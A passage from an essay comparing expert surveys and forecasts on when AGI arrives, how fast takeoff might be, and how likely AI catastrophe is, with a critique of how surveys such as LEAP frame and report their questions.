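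Some of the counts are also unreliable. Whether a company can build a decisive lead depends partly on whether it keeps its best systems to itself. Field and colleagues write in their summary that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly do this, but in their results they give the figure as half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer. They used Claude, an AI model, to sort interviews into categories for their charts, and one person devised the themes alone.

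### A date is not a speed

The largest current source of forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Clarke's respondents also disagreed widely and had little confidence in their answers, though the questions were quite different.

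In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the experts' median forecast for the arrival of AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI here meant a system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost.

Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century. More precisely, they assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines the medians of separate questions.)

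Other people give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its previous survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That is a harder standard than LEAP's, which is beating 90% of professionals, although LEAP's AGI also has to be affordable and on sale. The definitions therefore don't easily explain a gap of 20 years. Most of the gap probably comes from who answered. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, and people who volunteer to forecast for it probably expect fast progress.

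LEAP's experts have sometimes underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though that was only five of 15 problems. In spring 2026, the experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before that survey closed.

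These dates don't show how fast people expect takeoff to be. Someone can expect AGI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later, or AGI in 2028 followed by decades of steady improvement.

A recent discussion shows how the two questions get mixed up. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) talked to Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been one of Carlsmith's most pessimistic reviewers. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

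For this to happen, AI has to take over AI research in time, and progress then has to speed up enough. Someone who answers 20% might think the first step 80% likely and the second 25% likely, or the other way round. Erdil said he mainly doubted the feedback loop. He didn't think there was enough evidence that AI working with a fixed stock of hardware could improve itself enough to make, say, ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thought companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

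They also gave different dates. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. This is partly the same disagreement, because someone who expects AI to speed up its own development will also expect every later milestone to come sooner. If a survey asks only for dates, you can't tell how much the answers depend on beliefs about speed.

Patel invited Erdil and Kokotajlo because they disagreed, so their numbers don't show how common either view is.

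### Is rapid progress more dangerous?

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts how likely they thought a catastrophe directly caused by AI was, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
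|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

For the two later dates, the catastrophe is five times as likely if progress is rapid. If the same ratio held between fast and gradual takeoffs, someone who gave a fast takeoff only a one-in-six chance would still attribute half of the risk of catastrophe to it.

But the two scenarios the experts compared differ in how capable AI is in 2030, not in how suddenly it gets there. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. So a smooth takeoff that ended by 2030 would count as rapid, and an abrupt one in 2045 would fall under the slow scenario.

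The match between the 10% by 2100 and the median in Clarke's survey isn't evidence that opinion has stayed the same, because the respondents and the questions were different. Clarke's question had no deadline, wasn't conditional on rapid progress, and covered futures in which everyone survives but people permanently lose control. LEAP's question excludes those futures and includes disasters from which humanity recovers.

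The Forecasting Research Institute also had trouble measuring how likely experts thought rapid progress was. It asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and at first reported the answers as probabilities. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 30% of the panel will call it rapid, while another sees a 30% chance that everyone will call it rapid and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 30%, even though they expect very different outcomes. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

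### The same people, asked twice

LEAP is the clearest example of a survey that asked the same people the same question more than once. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, panellists predicted how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), 8 is one of the century (such as electricity), and 9 is one of the millennium (such as agriculture). Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

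LEAP repeated the question with the same people, so a change in respondents can't explain this rise. The rise is good evidence that some participants changed their minds, but not all in the same direction. While 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down by more. The question was about AI's importance by a certain year, so someone could give a higher answer because they expected AGI sooner, a faster takeoff, or more useful products.

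In 2022, AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a related one from 2019. Their answers could have shown whether individual researchers had changed their minds about an intelligence explosion, but the write-up of the 2022 survey doesn't include this group's results. Field had people rate the same statements twice, only minutes apart, before and after reading a short article. Their concern about AI rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

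Individual forecasters can change direction within a year. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic moved their forecasts for AGI later during 2025. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier. Surveys held only at the beginning and end of that period could have missed both changes.

Views about speed may have shifted too. In 2021 Yudkowsky complained that gradual-takeoff views were winning. In September 2026, the blogger who introduced Naam (2026) in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* described a "widespread belief" in fast takeoff among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and safety people. Both are impressions, and the blogger used "fast takeoff" for what happens as AI gets better at improving itself, which could include the year-long doublings Christiano considered gradual.

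Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that automated research would then fit a great deal of progress into a single year.

None of these surveys followed up with the people who had answered Clarke's or Bensinger's questions. Outsiders would find it hard to do so now because they can't identify most of the respondents.
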